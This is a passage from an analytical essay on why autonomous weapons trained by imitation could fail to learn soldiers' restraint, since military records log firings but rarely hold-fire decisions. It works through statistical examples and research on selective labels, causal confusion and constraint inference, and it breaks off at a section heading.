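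Units may also be able to choose what they upload. *Ready Soldier One* (2025), written by two US Army lawyers and published by the Lieber Institute at the US military academy at West Point, notes that press reports do not say whether units must submit all their footage. Units that can choose might leave out questionable attacks. The archive would then lack many of the worst decisions to fire as well as most decisions to hold fire, and would make the fighting look more consistently proper than it was.

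The two lawyers nevertheless favour the scheme on balance. They argue that requiring video creates a permanent record that investigators can use, which may deter unlawful attacks, and that a shortage of munitions gives units a reason not to waste them on hasty strikes. They acknowledge that units chasing points might attack on incomplete intelligence. They may well be right about accountability, since one video can be enough to investigate one attack. But learning restraint also requires records of the occasions when nobody attacked.

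A case in the Washington Post shows how little the labels may capture even when video exists. In April 2026, an attack drone from the Spartan Brigade, a unit of Ukraine's National Guard, flew at a Russian soldier in a field. He noticed it only when it was almost on him. He threw his hands above his head and began to run, and then the video cut out. A second video, from a surveillance drone, showed his body. The brigade submitted the footage for points. The Post could not independently verify it.

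It is unclear whether the soldier was surrendering. Raised hands suggest surrender and running suggests an attempt to escape, which would cost him the protection of Article 41, but a terrified man might do both without intending either. The pilot may also have had too little time to react. Whether the soldier was surrendering is the most important question about the video for a machine that was supposed to learn restraint. Yet the categories the analysts described to the BBC cover only how badly the attack damaged its target, and the scheme does not appear designed for questioning operational decisions, according to the Lieber Institute article. If the analysts accepted the submission, the entry would presumably show a successful attack on an infantryman.

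### Records kept to protect civilians

Even armed forces that want to reduce civilian casualties, and so might be expected to record more about restraint, were slow to count the harm. According to InterAction's *Defense Department Releases First-Ever Policy on Civilian Harm Mitigation*, when the commander of the international force in Afghanistan asked his subordinates for civilian casualty figures in 2007, nobody was counting them.

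*Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm* (Lewis and Ilachinski, 2022), a study from the American research organisation CNA, describes how US-led forces in Iraq began tracking civilian casualties in 2004, after a sharp rise in shootings at checkpoints and near convoys. They counted only casualties from these shootings, and recorded more than 500 in the first half of 2005. In Afghanistan, the international force started tracking civilian harm from all types of operation in late 2008. Its spreadsheet listed the date, time and place of each incident, the unit, the type of operation and the number of casualties. Neither count would have included a driver whom soldiers nearly shot but didn't.

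CNA's analysts have studied about 2,000 incidents from these and later conflicts, all involving civilian harm. Even a record of every engagement would omit the occasions when soldiers held fire. CNA's collection omits these occasions too, along with attacks that harmed no civilians, including those in which soldiers waited for bystanders to leave before firing.

Cases of harm are still useful for learning restraint because they show where it was missing. CNA's analysts found that troops in Iraq often fired on apparent threats from much farther away than self-defence required. In Afghanistan, after commanders restricted air strikes on residential compounds, several strikes still hit gatherings of people in the open. Other strikes began as urgent self-defence but continued after the danger had passed. Commanders responded with more specific guidance, and Lewis and Ilachinski report that civilian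 harm fell by 20 per cent within the first year of changes based on CNA's analysis.

This success is evidence that a record can be useful even without hold-fire decisions. But it came from analysts who studied investigation reports and other records to find out what went wrong, and from commanders who then put the lessons into words. Cases of harm do not show how other soldiers, facing a similar car or crowd, recognised that they should not shoot, which is the knowledge a designer would hope to get from experienced soldiers.

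CNA also monitored the share of strikes that harmed civilians. In January 2011 this measure showed that several types of operation in Afghanistan were becoming more dangerous to civilians, and headquarters changed its practices in time to reverse the trend. The measure is a sensible way to track how risky each strike is, but it is less suited to measuring restraint because it leaves out the opportunities to strike that soldiers declined.

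The percentage of strikes that harm civilians can mislead, as an invented example shows. A unit carries out forty strikes in one month and harms civilians in four of them, a rate of 10 per cent. The next month it has the same opportunities but spares half the targets. It harms civilians in three of its twenty strikes, so its rate rises to 15 per cent. By this measure the unit has become worse, although it fired half as often and harmed civilians in fewer strikes. Lewis and Ilachinski caution that a rising rate does not necessarily reflect badly on a force, since it also depends on the enemy's tactics and the type of operation. Dividing by the number of opportunities to strike would correctly show the second month as better, but nobody was counting opportunities.

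More recent advice on data collection has not filled this gap. Morais Figueiredo and Lewis (who also co-wrote the CNA study) suggest that armed forces record the weapon, the type of target, the circumstances of the attack, the affected infrastructure and the civilian harm that planners expected. All these fields describe attacks that took place. The report also advises commanders to exercise "tactical patience" and to let personnel pause or call off an attack if unforeseen risks to civilians appear. It does not recommend logging cancelled attacks, or near misses in which an attack went ahead and civilians narrowly escaped.

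The field for expected harm would be especially useful if it covered cancelled attacks. Planners may already have estimated the harm by the time a commander calls off a strike. If a headquarters kept these estimates with those for strikes that went ahead, an analyst could see roughly how much expected harm its officers would accept for different kinds of target. Some police forces record when officers draw a gun without firing it, which the section on recording hold-fire decisions discusses.

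### American policy and the cuts to it

The United States has the most detailed published policy of this kind. The Department of Defense's *Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response* (2023) sets out what its commands must do when they receive information that an operation may have killed or injured civilians. A specialised cell gathers the available information and checks it against data on military operations in the area. If a US operation could have caused the harm, the command assesses whether it "more likely than not" did. The command then archives the result with the date, place, type of operation, munitions, target and units involved, and any lessons learned.

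This process starts with a report of possible harm, so a cancelled strike does not trigger it. Neither does a near miss, unless someone mistakenly reports casualties. Nothing else in the policy requires commands to log either one. The policy does require commanders to archive data on US operations as far as practicable for later assessments. The archive may incidentally include some aborted attacks, but nobody would have to label them as decisions to hold fire.

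The omission is striking because, under the same policy, commanders should take protective measures beyond those the law requires when they consider it appropriate. One example is looking for alternatives to an attack that would endanger civilians, "even when the attack would be lawful". A commander who follows this advice and chooses not to attack has made the kind of decision a machine would need to learn from, but the policy does not require anyone to record it.

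It did provide for a tool that could have made such records easier to keep. The Secretary of the Army was to set up a data platform for the whole department, with standard formats for assessments, investigations and lessons learned. The platform was for information about civilian harm, but adding a field to a working database is easier than persuading every command to build its own database.

That platform has lost its funding. The Department of Defense Inspector General (2026) reviewed the policy's underlying action plan, which contained 133 actions under eleven objectives. By February 2025, the department had mostly completed seven objectives and partly completed the other four. The platform was on schedule for first use that October. Progress had already been slower than planned, partly because offices struggled to hire qualified staff and the steering committee gave them too little guidance.

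In the same month, the acting head of policy and the Secretary of the Army separately proposed major changes to the programme. The Secretary of Defense had announced no decision on them by April 2026, but parts of the department acted anyway. They ended funding for the platform, stopped holding steering committee meetings, and lost or reassigned many of the people who worked on civilian harm. An official at one of the regional and functional commands that run US operations said the command had largely given up its staff and responsibilities in this area by March 2025.

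The Inspector General warned that the department might no longer comply with its own policy, which federal law requires it to have, and recommended a plan to meet the law's requirements. The Under Secretary for policy replied that reviews were under way but did not agree that such a plan was necessary.

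## What imitation learns from an incomplete record

If an army writes a report whenever its soldiers fire but seldom when they hold fire, an imitation learner gets a lopsided sample of their decisions. The argument's third premise is that a learner cannot acquire what its data do not distinguish. We can calculate the effect on an imitation learner because the method is simple. It estimates how often people took each action in each kind of situation, then acts accordingly.

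### How gaps in the log change the firing rate

Suppose that in situation x, soldiers fire in a proportion p of their opportunities. The army logs every firing, but logs a hold-fire decision only with probability s(x), which can differ between situations. Firings then enter the log in proportion to p, and hold-fire decisions in proportion to (1 − p)s(x). A model trained on the log learns that soldiers fire at the rate

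p / (p + (1 − p)s(x))

The log keeps every firing but only a fraction s(x) of the hold-fire decisions. If s(x) is 1, the log is complete and the model learns p. If s(x) is 0, the model learns that soldiers always fire, even if they almost never do. In between, the incomplete log multiplies the odds of firing (the number of firings per hold-fire decision) by 1/s(x).

In an invented example, soldiers have 400 opportunities to shoot an armed man who is alone, and fire in 60. They have 610 opportunities to shoot an armed man standing beside children, and fire in 10. Overall they hold fire 93 per cent of the time, the same rate as in the police survey discussed in the section on recording hold-fire decisions. The table compares two logs of these decisions. The even log includes 5 per cent of hold-fire decisions in both situations. The uneven log includes 20 per cent of them when the man is alone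 but only 0.5 per cent when he is beside children.

| | Armed man alone | Armed man beside children |
|---|---|---|
| Opportunities | 400 | 610 |
| Firings | 60 | 10 |
| True firing rate | 15% | 1.6% |
| Hold-fire decisions in the even log | 17 of 340 | 30 of 600 |
| Rate learned from the even log | 78% | 25% |
| Hold-fire decisions in the uneven log | 68 of 340 | 3 of 600 |
| Rate learned from the uneven log | 47% | 77% |

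A model trained on the even log gets both firing rates badly wrong, but it still learns that soldiers are much less likely to fire when children are present. The odds of firing are 10.6 times as high when the man is alone, both in reality and in the log.

That would do little to protect the people facing the machine. If it always took the action to which it assigned the higher probability, it would shoot every lone armed man, although the soldiers spared 85 per cent of them. With 5 per cent logging, it would shoot in any situation where soldiers had fired at more than one in 21 opportunities. If it instead fired at random at the rates it had learned, it would fire about 464 times in 1,010 opportunities, compared with the soldiers' 70.

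The uneven log is worse because it reverses the comparison, making soldiers appear more likely to fire when children are present. This happens whenever the army is more than 10.6 times as likely to log a hold-fire decision about a lone man as one about a man beside children, and here it is 40 times as likely. Such unevenness is plausible because people have less reason to record a decision when it is obvious. A soldier may have to explain to his commander why he let a lone gunman go, but not why he didn't shoot into a group of children.

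Engineers usually test a model on data left out of its training, but that would not expose the error here. The test entries would come from the same log and have the same gaps, so a model that predicted firing in 77 per cent of the cases with children would appear accurate. Medicine has a similar problem. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026), a study of heart diagnosis, cites evidence that testing a model only on patients whose outcomes are known can give a substantially wrong idea of how it would perform on everyone else.

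### Rare decisions and selected ones

A shortage of one kind of decision is not a serious problem by itself, and researchers often create such a shortage deliberately. Most pairs of countries are at peace in most years, so a political scientist may collect data on every year of conflict but only a random sample of peaceful years, as the statistics notes *Rare Events* explain. Epidemiologists use the same approach, called case-control sampling, when they compare people who have a disease with a separate sample of people who do not.

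Analysts commonly fit such data with logistic regression, a model in which each feature of a situation raises or lowers the logarithm of the odds. Prentice and Pyke showed in 1979 that case-control sampling biases only the model's intercept, a constant that sets the overall level, and not the estimated effect of each feature, according to *Combining case-control studies for identifiability and efficiency improvement in logistic regression* (2021). The even log is a case-control sample, so the ratio of 10.6 did not change.

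The intercept is also repairable with one extra fact. King and Zeng (2001), in *Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data*, recommend corrections for data on rare events. One of them, which *Density Ratio Estimation and Neyman Pearson Classification with Missing Data* (2023) writes out as a formula, subtracts this amount from the intercept:

ln[ ((1 − τ) / τ) × (y / (1 − y)) ]

Here τ is the true share of opportunities that end in firing, and y is the share of log entries that are firings. In the example, τ is 70 out of 1,010, and y in the even log is 70 out of 117. The expression in the square brackets equals 20, which is 1/s. After the subtraction, the model gives the true rates of 15 and 1.6 per cent. An army with an even log would therefore need only one more number, the overall share of opportunities in which its soldiers fired.

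The same correction applied to the uneven log gives firing rates of 6 per cent for a lone man and 20 per cent for a man beside children. These rates are still in the wrong order, but the mistake is harder to notice because they look much more believable than the uncorrected 47 and 77 per cent.

If the army knew s(x) for each situation, it could correct the uneven log by counting each hold-fire entry as 1/s(x) decisions. Each of the 68 entries about lone men would count as 5 decisions, and each of the 3 about men beside children would count as 200, which restores the true totals of 340 and 600. This works on average, but an estimate based on only three entries depends heavily on chance. With one entry instead of three, the estimated firing rate beside children would be 4.8 per cent, and with six it would be 0.8 per cent. There is also about a one in twenty chance that the log would contain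 no hold-fire entries about men beside children, and then this method could not correct their count.

Allison (2012) argues in *Logistic Regression for Rare Events* that the number of cases of the rarer outcome matters, rather than their share of the sample. Twenty events in a sample of 1,000 are a problem, but 2,000 in a sample of 100,000 are plenty. The outcome that is scarce in a military log can be the most common one on the battlefield.

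The bigger obstacle is that nobody in an army sets s(x), the rate at which soldiers' decisions to hold fire are logged in situation x. That rate depends on forms, habits, staff and embarrassment, all of which vary with the situation. A researcher who draws a random sample of peaceful years, by contrast, knows the sampling rate because she set it. Reweighting can correct for missing decisions when s(x) is known, but when it is unknown and varies with the situation, the correction can't be worked out from the log alone.

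### What an unknown gap leaves possible

The uneven log has 13 entries about men beside children, of which 10 record firing and 3 record holding fire. A different army could have produced the same entries from only 16 opportunities, by firing in 10 and logging half of the other 6. Its soldiers would have fired 62.5 per cent of the time, compared with 1.6 per cent in the first army. No imitation learner could distinguish these armies, as with the two patrols that left identical files, so the third premise is correct to this extent.

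The log still puts an upper limit on how often soldiers fired. Because s(x) cannot exceed 1, gaps in the record of hold-fire decisions can only make soldiers look readier to fire than they were, so the true rates can be no higher than the learned rates of 47 and 77 per cent. If a log showed firing in only 2 per cent of some type of case, the true rate would be at most 2 per cent, apart from chance variation. A log can therefore show that soldiers were restrained in a situation, but not that they were unrestrained. This limit holds only if the army logs every firing. If units leave out questionable attacks, as Ukrainian units may be able to do, the true rate could be higher than the learned one.

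The range narrows if the army knows there were 1,010 opportunities in total, but not how they divide between the two situations. The uneven log is then missing 869 hold-fire decisions, which could be split between the situations in any way. The firing rate must be between 6 and 47 per cent for lone men, and between 1.1 and 77 per cent beside children. These ranges overlap too much to show which situation made soldiers more cautious.

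An analyst could narrow the bounds further by assuming that the two logging rates differ by no more than a factor of two. The analyst would then conclude from the log that children definitely make firing more likely. That conclusion would be wrong, because the rates differ by a factor of forty.

Two fields study related problems. The first concerns selective labels, where an earlier decision determines which outcomes anyone observes. Lakkaraju and colleagues formalised the problem in 2017, and *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) explains their main example, bail. A judge who jails a defendant before trial never finds out whether the defendant would have come back to court. The court still has a file on the defendant that lacks only the outcome, whereas a soldier's decision to hold fire may not be recorded at all.

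Selective labels matter more directly if a designer wants the machine to learn which decisions were right, not just which ones soldiers made. Investigators may discover whether a man was a fighter after a soldier shoots him, but they may never find out if the soldier lets him go. *Perils of Label Indeterminacy* (2025), a study of predicting recovery after cardiac arrest, found that models with similar accuracy on patients with known outcomes could make drastically different predictions for patients whose outcomes were unknown. Two models might likewise make similar predictions about the people soldiers shot but different ones about those they spared.

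*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) derives only bounds on how well an algorithm could do when judges see things that are not in the file. Exact answers require assuming that unobserved cases resemble observed ones with the same recorded facts, and that every kind of case has some chance of being observed. The first assumption is doubtful for soldiers, since the hold-fire decisions that people write down are probably the unusual ones.

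The second field is positive-unlabelled learning, where a data set has some labelled examples of a category and a large pool of unlabelled items that may or may not belong to it. *Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data under the Selected At Random Assumption* (2018) gives the example of doctors who test both ill and healthy patients but store only the positive results. In military drone video, analysts might label a few hold-fire decisions and leave many more unlabelled, mixed with moments when nobody decided anything.

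The unlabelled footage is useful because it shows situations the log leaves out. If analysts could find all 610 opportunities to shoot a man beside children, they could calculate the firing rate without any hold-fire labels, by dividing the 10 firings by 610. But they would first have to rule out moments when nobody had noticed the man or nobody had a weapon within reach.

Many methods for learning from incomplete labels assume that every member of a category has the same chance of being labelled, which *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption* (2018) says is often untrue of real data. Without that assumption, the data show only the probability that soldiers held fire multiplied by the probability that an analyst labelled it when they did. Three labels in 600 stretches of video could mean that soldiers held fire in all 600 and analysts labelled one in 200, or that soldiers held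 fire in six and analysts labelled half of those.

Furmańczyk, Mielniczuk and colleagues (2022), in *Double logistic regression approach to biased positive-unlabeled data*, prove that the two probabilities can be separated if both follow logistic curves with different parameters. This is an advance, but it depends on the assumed shape of the curves, and there is no guarantee that record-keeping in a busy headquarters follows a logistic curve. Because the two probabilities can be multiplied in either order with the same result, an analyst would also still have to decide which curve describes the soldiers and which describes the labelling.

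### What the soldier knew and the camera did not store

Even a log of every decision can mislead an imitation learner if it omits the information the soldiers acted on. Suppose 100 men who look alike on video approach a checkpoint. The soldiers hear over the radio that 20 of the men are carrying bombs. They shoot 18 of those 20 and let the other 82 men through, including two bombers. The army logs all 100 decisions but not the radio messages.

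The model learns that soldiers shoot 18 per cent of men who look like this. If it fires at that rate, it will shoot about 14 of the 80 harmless men and let about 16 of the 20 bombers pass. It will fire as often as the soldiers did, but mostly at harmless men. If it always takes the more common action, it will never fire, which looks like restraint but lets all 20 bombers pass.

Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska (2025) analyse this problem mathematically in *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding*. They distinguish facts that the expert knew but the data omit from disturbances that neither the expert nor the learner observes. In their example, airline staff set prices knowing about seasons and events that the data omit, while fluctuating costs that the staff don't know about also move the prices. They note that a learner generally cannot recover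 the expert's policy without further assumptions. It can at most aim for the expert's average action, given everything recorded so far.

A longer recording can help, because earlier events may hint at the missing fact. If the soldiers raise their weapons after a radio message, the video partly reveals what they heard. To recover the best available policy, Shao and colleagues assume that unseen disturbances fade after a known number of steps and are added to the expert's action. Wind can add a few degrees to a steering angle, but it is less clear what adding a disturbance to a decision to fire would mean.

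Driving researchers have tried removing the hidden information from the expert instead. Many train a car in simulation to copy a program that knows the exact position of everything, including pedestrians the car's cameras cannot see. *LEAD* (Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues, 2025) restricted this expert to what the learner could also detect, and made it drive more cautiously in the dark and heavy rain. On long routes, the learner's driving score rose from 22.5 to 34.1, although the expert drove no better. On short routes, the score rose only from 83.6 to 84.9.

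An army can't remove the influence of radio traffic from decisions soldiers have already made. It could store the radio traffic alongside the video, or train its machine only on decisions that soldiers made from the video alone. The second option suits drone crews better than infantry, who can hear, smell and talk to the people around them.

Another approach gives the learner an account of what causes what. Tagor, Li and Bareinboim (2026), in *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning*, trained simulated robots on tasks with hidden influences. In one task, an ant-like robot must find its way through a maze while an unseen wind disturbs its movements and its compass. Ordinary imitators learned to steer by the compass, walked into walls when the wind changed, and almost never succeeded. The causal methods averaged 90 per cent of the expert's success rate by ignoring the compass.

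These methods could ignore the compass because they had a diagram of which variables affect which. For a military version, someone would have to specify what influences a soldier's decision to fire and what merely accompanies it. That would bring back some of the explicit description that learning from tacit judgment was supposed to avoid.

### Misleading cues

A record can also contain too much. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a hypothetical car that learns to brake by watching a human driver through a camera that also films the dashboard. A dashboard light comes on whenever the driver brakes, and because the light predicts braking so well, the model learns to brake only when it is on. The model then fails on the road, where no human presses the brake first. A model that cannot see the dashboard drives better, because it has to learn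 to brake for pedestrians instead.

After deciding to strike, a drone operator may zoom in, centre the crosshairs and hold the camera steady. A model trained on footage of such attacks could learn that soldiers fire at people who are in the middle of a steady, enlarged picture. Its decisions would then depend on whatever controls the camera, and children at the edge of the frame might have no effect on them.

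To test the idea, de Haan and colleagues trained pairs of imitators on two simple control tasks and three Atari games. One imitator in each pair could also see the expert's previous action, for example as a number in the corner of the screen. All the imitators predicted the expert's choices almost perfectly on demonstrations they had not seen. But when they acted on their own, those with the extra information either needed many more demonstrations to do as well or never caught up. In Pong, the imitator with the extra information predicted the expert's choices more accurately than the other but played worse.

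They also cite an experiment by Wang and colleagues in a realistic driving game. A model that received the car's recent path predicted the demonstrations better than one that did not, but it averaged 6.49 collisions while the other averaged 3.38, though both figures varied widely. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) later named this the copycat problem, because the model learns to repeat its last action. History can still be useful, because it can provide clues to facts the recording omits.

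As a remedy, De Haan and colleagues train a model to represent many hypotheses about which inputs matter, then choose between them. The machine can try the hypotheses and see which scores best, or ask an expert what to do when the hypotheses lead to different actions. Trying them worked within tens of attempts on the two control tasks. It also helped in the games, but asking an expert did not help there. For a weapon, trials would be acceptable only in simulation. Asking soldiers is possible, and is discussed in the section on asking soldiers to choose.

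Later work has found more remedies, but no general one. *GABRIL* (2025) uses recordings of where people looked to steer a model towards what they attended to. Gaze data from soldiers could also help show whether they had noticed a man, but not what they heard. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (Guo, Dong and colleagues, 2026) still describes such confusion as "a standing hazard of imitation learning rather than a solved problem". It notes that each case has needed its own fix, unless engineers repeatedly ask an expert, which is expensive.

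Their own example is a small model that learns from human operators how to correct a robot's movements. They prove that if the model receives the robot's intended movement as an input, its task becomes equivalent to copying the operator from scratch, and no amount of data changes this. The correction worked once they removed that input. In a test of inserting a plug into a socket, two hours of human data raised the robot's success rate from 10 to 53 per cent.

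### When the record is full of inaction

Driving data record a car continuously, including when it does nothing, whereas a military log may have no entry for a soldier's decision not to fire. In *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019) recorded a simulated expert driver every tenth of a second, so a single decision to wait thirty seconds at a red light would produce 300 entries.

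The models made the opposite error. Some cars stopped and never moved again, which the researchers call the inertia problem. A stopped car in the data nearly always stays stopped a moment later, so the models learned to associate low speed with not accelerating. More data often made the problem worse. In an unfamiliar town and weather, with no traffic, a model trained on 10 hours of driving succeeded on 91 per cent of its trips and ran out of time on 4 per cent. One trained on 100 hours succeeded on 55 per cent and ran out of time on 42 per cent. In the new town with familiar weather, however, the model with more data timed out less often. Training the model to predict its own speed from the camera image reduced the problem but did not eliminate it.

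An army that began recording every second of its drone flights could have the same problem. Nearly every second would show a crew not firing, and a model could learn that a crew that has not yet fired will not fire now. That would make the model passive without teaching it whom to spare.

A continuous record also does not guarantee that a model will connect what it detects with the need to hold back. *Perceives but Doesn't Brake* (2026) tested driving models by adding a hazard to 24 reconstructed road scenes. Front collisions rose from about one in four runs to about four in five. Of 18 scenes driven safely without the hazard, 13 ended in a collision once it was added. Similarly, a weapon might recognise children perfectly and still not have learned what soldiers do when they see them.

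Such failures have taught robotics engineers to delete inaction from demonstrations. Cowling (2026), in *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations*, trained a robot arm to put a ball in a basket. Each demonstration began with a pause, typically 2.8 seconds long, before the operator moved. One type of model copied the pause, so the arm never started in 106 of 110 attempts. After Cowling cut the pauses, the arm failed to start in only 15 of 150.

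Some pauses carry information, so deleting pauses is sensible only when they don't. *MoMaGen* (2025) removes moments when operators hesitated before grasping an object because they had trouble judging depth. *Exploiting Policy Idling for Dexterous Manipulation* (2025) warns that filtering out small movements can hurt performance, since robots tend to make them where precision matters most. A soldier's hesitation might be the only visible sign of a decision.

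*CrafterDojo* (2025), a project on agents in a survival game, filters more carefully. Doing nothing made up half of the recorded actions. The project deleted sleep and any pause shorter than 20 steps, but kept longer waits, such as standing beside a stone that blocks a skeleton's arrows. Inaction fell to about 3 per cent of the record, and the agent's score rose slightly. The rule works because useful waits in the game tend to be long. But a soldier can decide to spare someone in under a second, and this kind of filter would remove that decision as noise.

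Robots also show what happens when the data contain no examples of holding still. Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act*, tested six models that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. Every demonstration in the usual training data starts with a task and ends when the robot completes it, and some engineers also delete the motionless steps. Such data are the formula's extreme case, where s(x) is zero. When given a blank instruction in a simulated kitchen, all six models moved the robot in all 200 starting scenes. Five of them completed a task nobody had requested, in 30.5 to 94 per cent of trials.

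Telling the models not to move if they had no task stopped none of them. A separate check compared the movement a model planned for the given instruction with the one it planned for a blank instruction, and held the arm still if the two were nearly the same. This kept five of the six models still when the instruction was blank or meaningless.

Jang and colleagues also retrained one model with examples of holding still, which made up about 15 per cent of its training samples. The retrained model no longer completed tasks when it had no meaningful instruction, but only one of three training runs produced a model that reliably kept the arm in place. The added examples all used blank, neutral or random text as instructions. When the instruction described something impossible, such as a task with a missing object, the robot still started to move.

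## Inferring limits from what soldiers never did

Imitation learning uses only what people did, while constraint inference compares what they did with what their goal would have led them to do. A difference between the two suggests a constraint. If every taxi driver in a city takes the long way round a park, a visitor can guess that cars aren't allowed through it, even without seeing a driver try. Constraint inference is the strongest technical objection to the argument's third premise, that a learner cannot acquire what its data do not distinguish, because it treats the absence of an action as data.

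### From a missing action to a prohibition

Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned this kind of guess into a calculation. It has four steps:

1. Assume a goal, such as reaching a destination by a short route, and list the courses of action that were open to the people in the demonstrations.
2. Work out how likely each course would be if only the goal mattered. Its probability is e^R / Z, where R measures how well the course serves the goal and Z is the sum of e^R over all the available courses. People therefore usually choose good courses, but sometimes choose worse ones.
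3. Take a possible prohibition, delete every course that would break it, and share out the lost probability among the remaining courses in proportion.
4. Choose the prohibition that makes the demonstrations most likely. This is the one that deletes the most probability without deleting anything people actually did.

In an invented example, a drone unit's goal is to stop enemy mortar teams as quickly as possible. If nothing else mattered, a crew that found a team in a school courtyard would strike it there 80 per cent of the time, follow it until it left 15 per cent of the time, and give up 5 per cent of the time. In ten such cases, no crew strikes in the courtyard. A prohibition on striking there would reduce the first probability to zero and raise the other two to 75 and 25 per cent. Either remaining choice is therefore five times as likely under the prohibition as without it, and ten such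 choices are 5^10 times as likely.

In general, if a prohibition removes a share m of the probability, it makes N compliant demonstrations more likely by a factor of

(1 − m)^(−N)

This follows from Scobee and Sastry's equations. With m = 0.8 and N = 10, the factor is about 9.8 million. Someone who initially put the odds against such a prohibition at a million to one should conclude that it is almost ten times as likely to exist as not, even though no crew ever mentioned a rule.

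A prohibition on something nobody wanted to do is much harder to detect. If crews would have struck in the courtyard only 1 per cent of the time anyway, ten cases without a strike raise the likelihood by a factor of just 1.1. Scobee and Sastry saw this in a simulation in which travellers crossed a 9-by-9 grid from the bottom-left corner to the bottom-right. From 100 journeys, the method identified forbidden places, a forbidden move and a forbidden type of terrain. It missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left, because travellers heading right had little reason to make that move.

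An action that soldiers never considered can still be evidence of a limit if they would have taken it had they cared only about their goal. Scharre's team never considered shooting the girl who scouted for the Taliban. If caring only about protecting their position would have led them to shoot her, a constraint learner could still count the case.

The method also needs a limit on the number of prohibitions, because otherwise the best fit comes from forbidding everything that nobody did. Scobee and Sastry therefore add one prohibition at a time, starting with the one that improves the fit most, and stop when the next would barely improve it. With fewer than ten demonstrations and a lax stopping rule, many of the prohibitions the method found were false. A weapon trained that way might hold fire in any situation its soldiers had not met before.

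They also tested the method on 16 volunteers who walked to a fixed point around an obstacle on the floor. They first learned how people normally chose routes across the empty floor, then looked for changes when the obstacle was there. The method found the obstacle but also marked three squares that were not part of it. An army could similarly compare its crews' decisions before and after a rule change, such as the restrictions on air strikes against residential compounds in Afghanistan, if it had recorded the compounds that crews found but did not strike.

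### How much the early methods recovered

*Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (Chou, Berenson and Ozay, 2018) used a stricter form of the same reasoning a year earlier. If an expert always takes the most efficient permitted route, any more efficient route must break some rule. A 5-by-5 grid has about 34 million possible sets of forbidden squares. Four demonstrations cut this to 256 if the learner only marks as safe the squares the expert used, and to 3 if it also considers the more efficient routes the expert did not take.

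No further demonstrations could have reduced the three possibilities to one, because no task existed in which a better route would pass through only one of the two doubtful squares. More generally, Chou and colleagues prove that their method can confirm only the outer layer of a forbidden region, as thick as one step. A route to the middle has to cross the edge first, so a forbidden edge is enough to explain why nobody took it. Likewise, soldiers who always walk around a shrine may reveal that its gate is off limits, but they would take the same route whether or not the rooms inside were too.

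These methods worked only on small grids or needed a model of how the world responds to each action. Anwar, Malik and colleagues (2021), in *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the list of possible prohibitions with a neural network that predicts whether an action is allowed in a given situation. In their example, the shorter of two bridges has a lion on it. A robot with no information about the lion can still learn to avoid that bridge from an expert who takes the longer one.

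In one experiment, a simulated four-legged robot learned from an expert that stayed out of a forbidden area. Inferring the constraint worked as well as a method adapted from imitation learning. Anwar and colleagues then transferred what each method had learned to other robots, including one with two disabled legs. The robots given the inferred constraint performed as well as an expert. Those given what the adapted imitation method had learned also stayed out of the forbidden area, but it ruled out so much else that they did worse at their tasks than robots given no constraint. This is a reason to prefer inferred limits to copied actions for weapons, since a drone cannot copy the movements of a rifleman at a checkpoint but might be able to stay within the same limits.

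### When ten cases are not worth ten cases

The factor of 9.8 million assumes that the record includes ten cases in which a crew had found a mortar team in a school courtyard and could have struck it. It also assumes that the designer knows what the crews were trying to achieve, and that the crews were reasonably good at it.

The result depends heavily on the crews' goal, because the goal affects m. Suppose the crews had been told to save their missiles for tanks, and would have struck only 10 per cent of mortar teams wherever they were. The ten cases would then make a prohibition on striking in school courtyards only 2.9 times as likely, but a designer who did not know about the tanks would still calculate 9.8 million.

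If the crews choose poorly, the learner may infer that the better options they missed were forbidden. Chou and colleagues allowed for this in an experiment with people steering a car in a driving simulator. They treated a route as certainly forbidden only if its cost was less than 90 per cent of the cost of the driver's route, and gave routes closer in cost a lower probability of being forbidden. The resulting map still showed the obstacles, though with more errors than in their other experiments. A similar margin for soldiers would have to be wide, since even experts disagree about the best course of action in combat.

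The formula also multiplies the probabilities of the ten cases as if the cases were independent. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that the unit had run out of missiles for the whole period. Ten cases without a strike then have a probability of at least 5 per cent even if there was no prohibition, so they can make a prohibition no more than 20 times as likely. A hundred cases from the same period would not raise that limit. Ten cases from ten units in different months would be much stronger evidence, because the units are less likely to have all run out of missiles.

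### A file that contains only firings

Now suppose the army's file contains thirty strikes on mortar teams, all in open fields, and no cases in which a crew found a team in a school courtyard and held fire. For a prohibition on striking in courtyards, N is zero and the formula gives a factor of 1, so the file is no evidence for or against the prohibition. The crews may have spared every team they found in a courtyard without recording it, or they may never have found one there. To this extent, the third premise still holds.

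Other information can sometimes reveal opportunities that are missing from the file of strikes. Suppose radar shows that half of the mortar teams in the area were firing from courtyards, and that the crews could have found and struck them as easily as those in fields. If the crews did not care where a team was, the chance that all thirty strikes would be in fields is about one in a billion. Together with the radar count, the same file is strong evidence of restraint.

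A strike on one target can also be evidence of restraint towards another. If video shows that a crew hit a truck on an empty road while a more valuable radar vehicle stood beside a block of flats, the strike counts as an example of compliance with a prohibition on attacks near housing. The learner would need a record of the whole scene, not just the truck, and a good estimate of each target's value.

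Firings can also refute a prohibition. Scobee and Sastry's method looks for hard constraints, which people never break, so it rejects any prohibition that even one demonstration violates. If crews held fire in 99 courtyards and struck in one, the method cannot learn a complete ban on striking in courtyards, though it may find a narrower ban that leaves out the exception. This is true even if the crew that fired had failed to notice the school, misunderstood its orders or committed a crime. A log is therefore particularly bad for learning hard constraints if it keeps every firing but loses most of the hold-fire decisions that would support them.

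### Limits that people sometimes break

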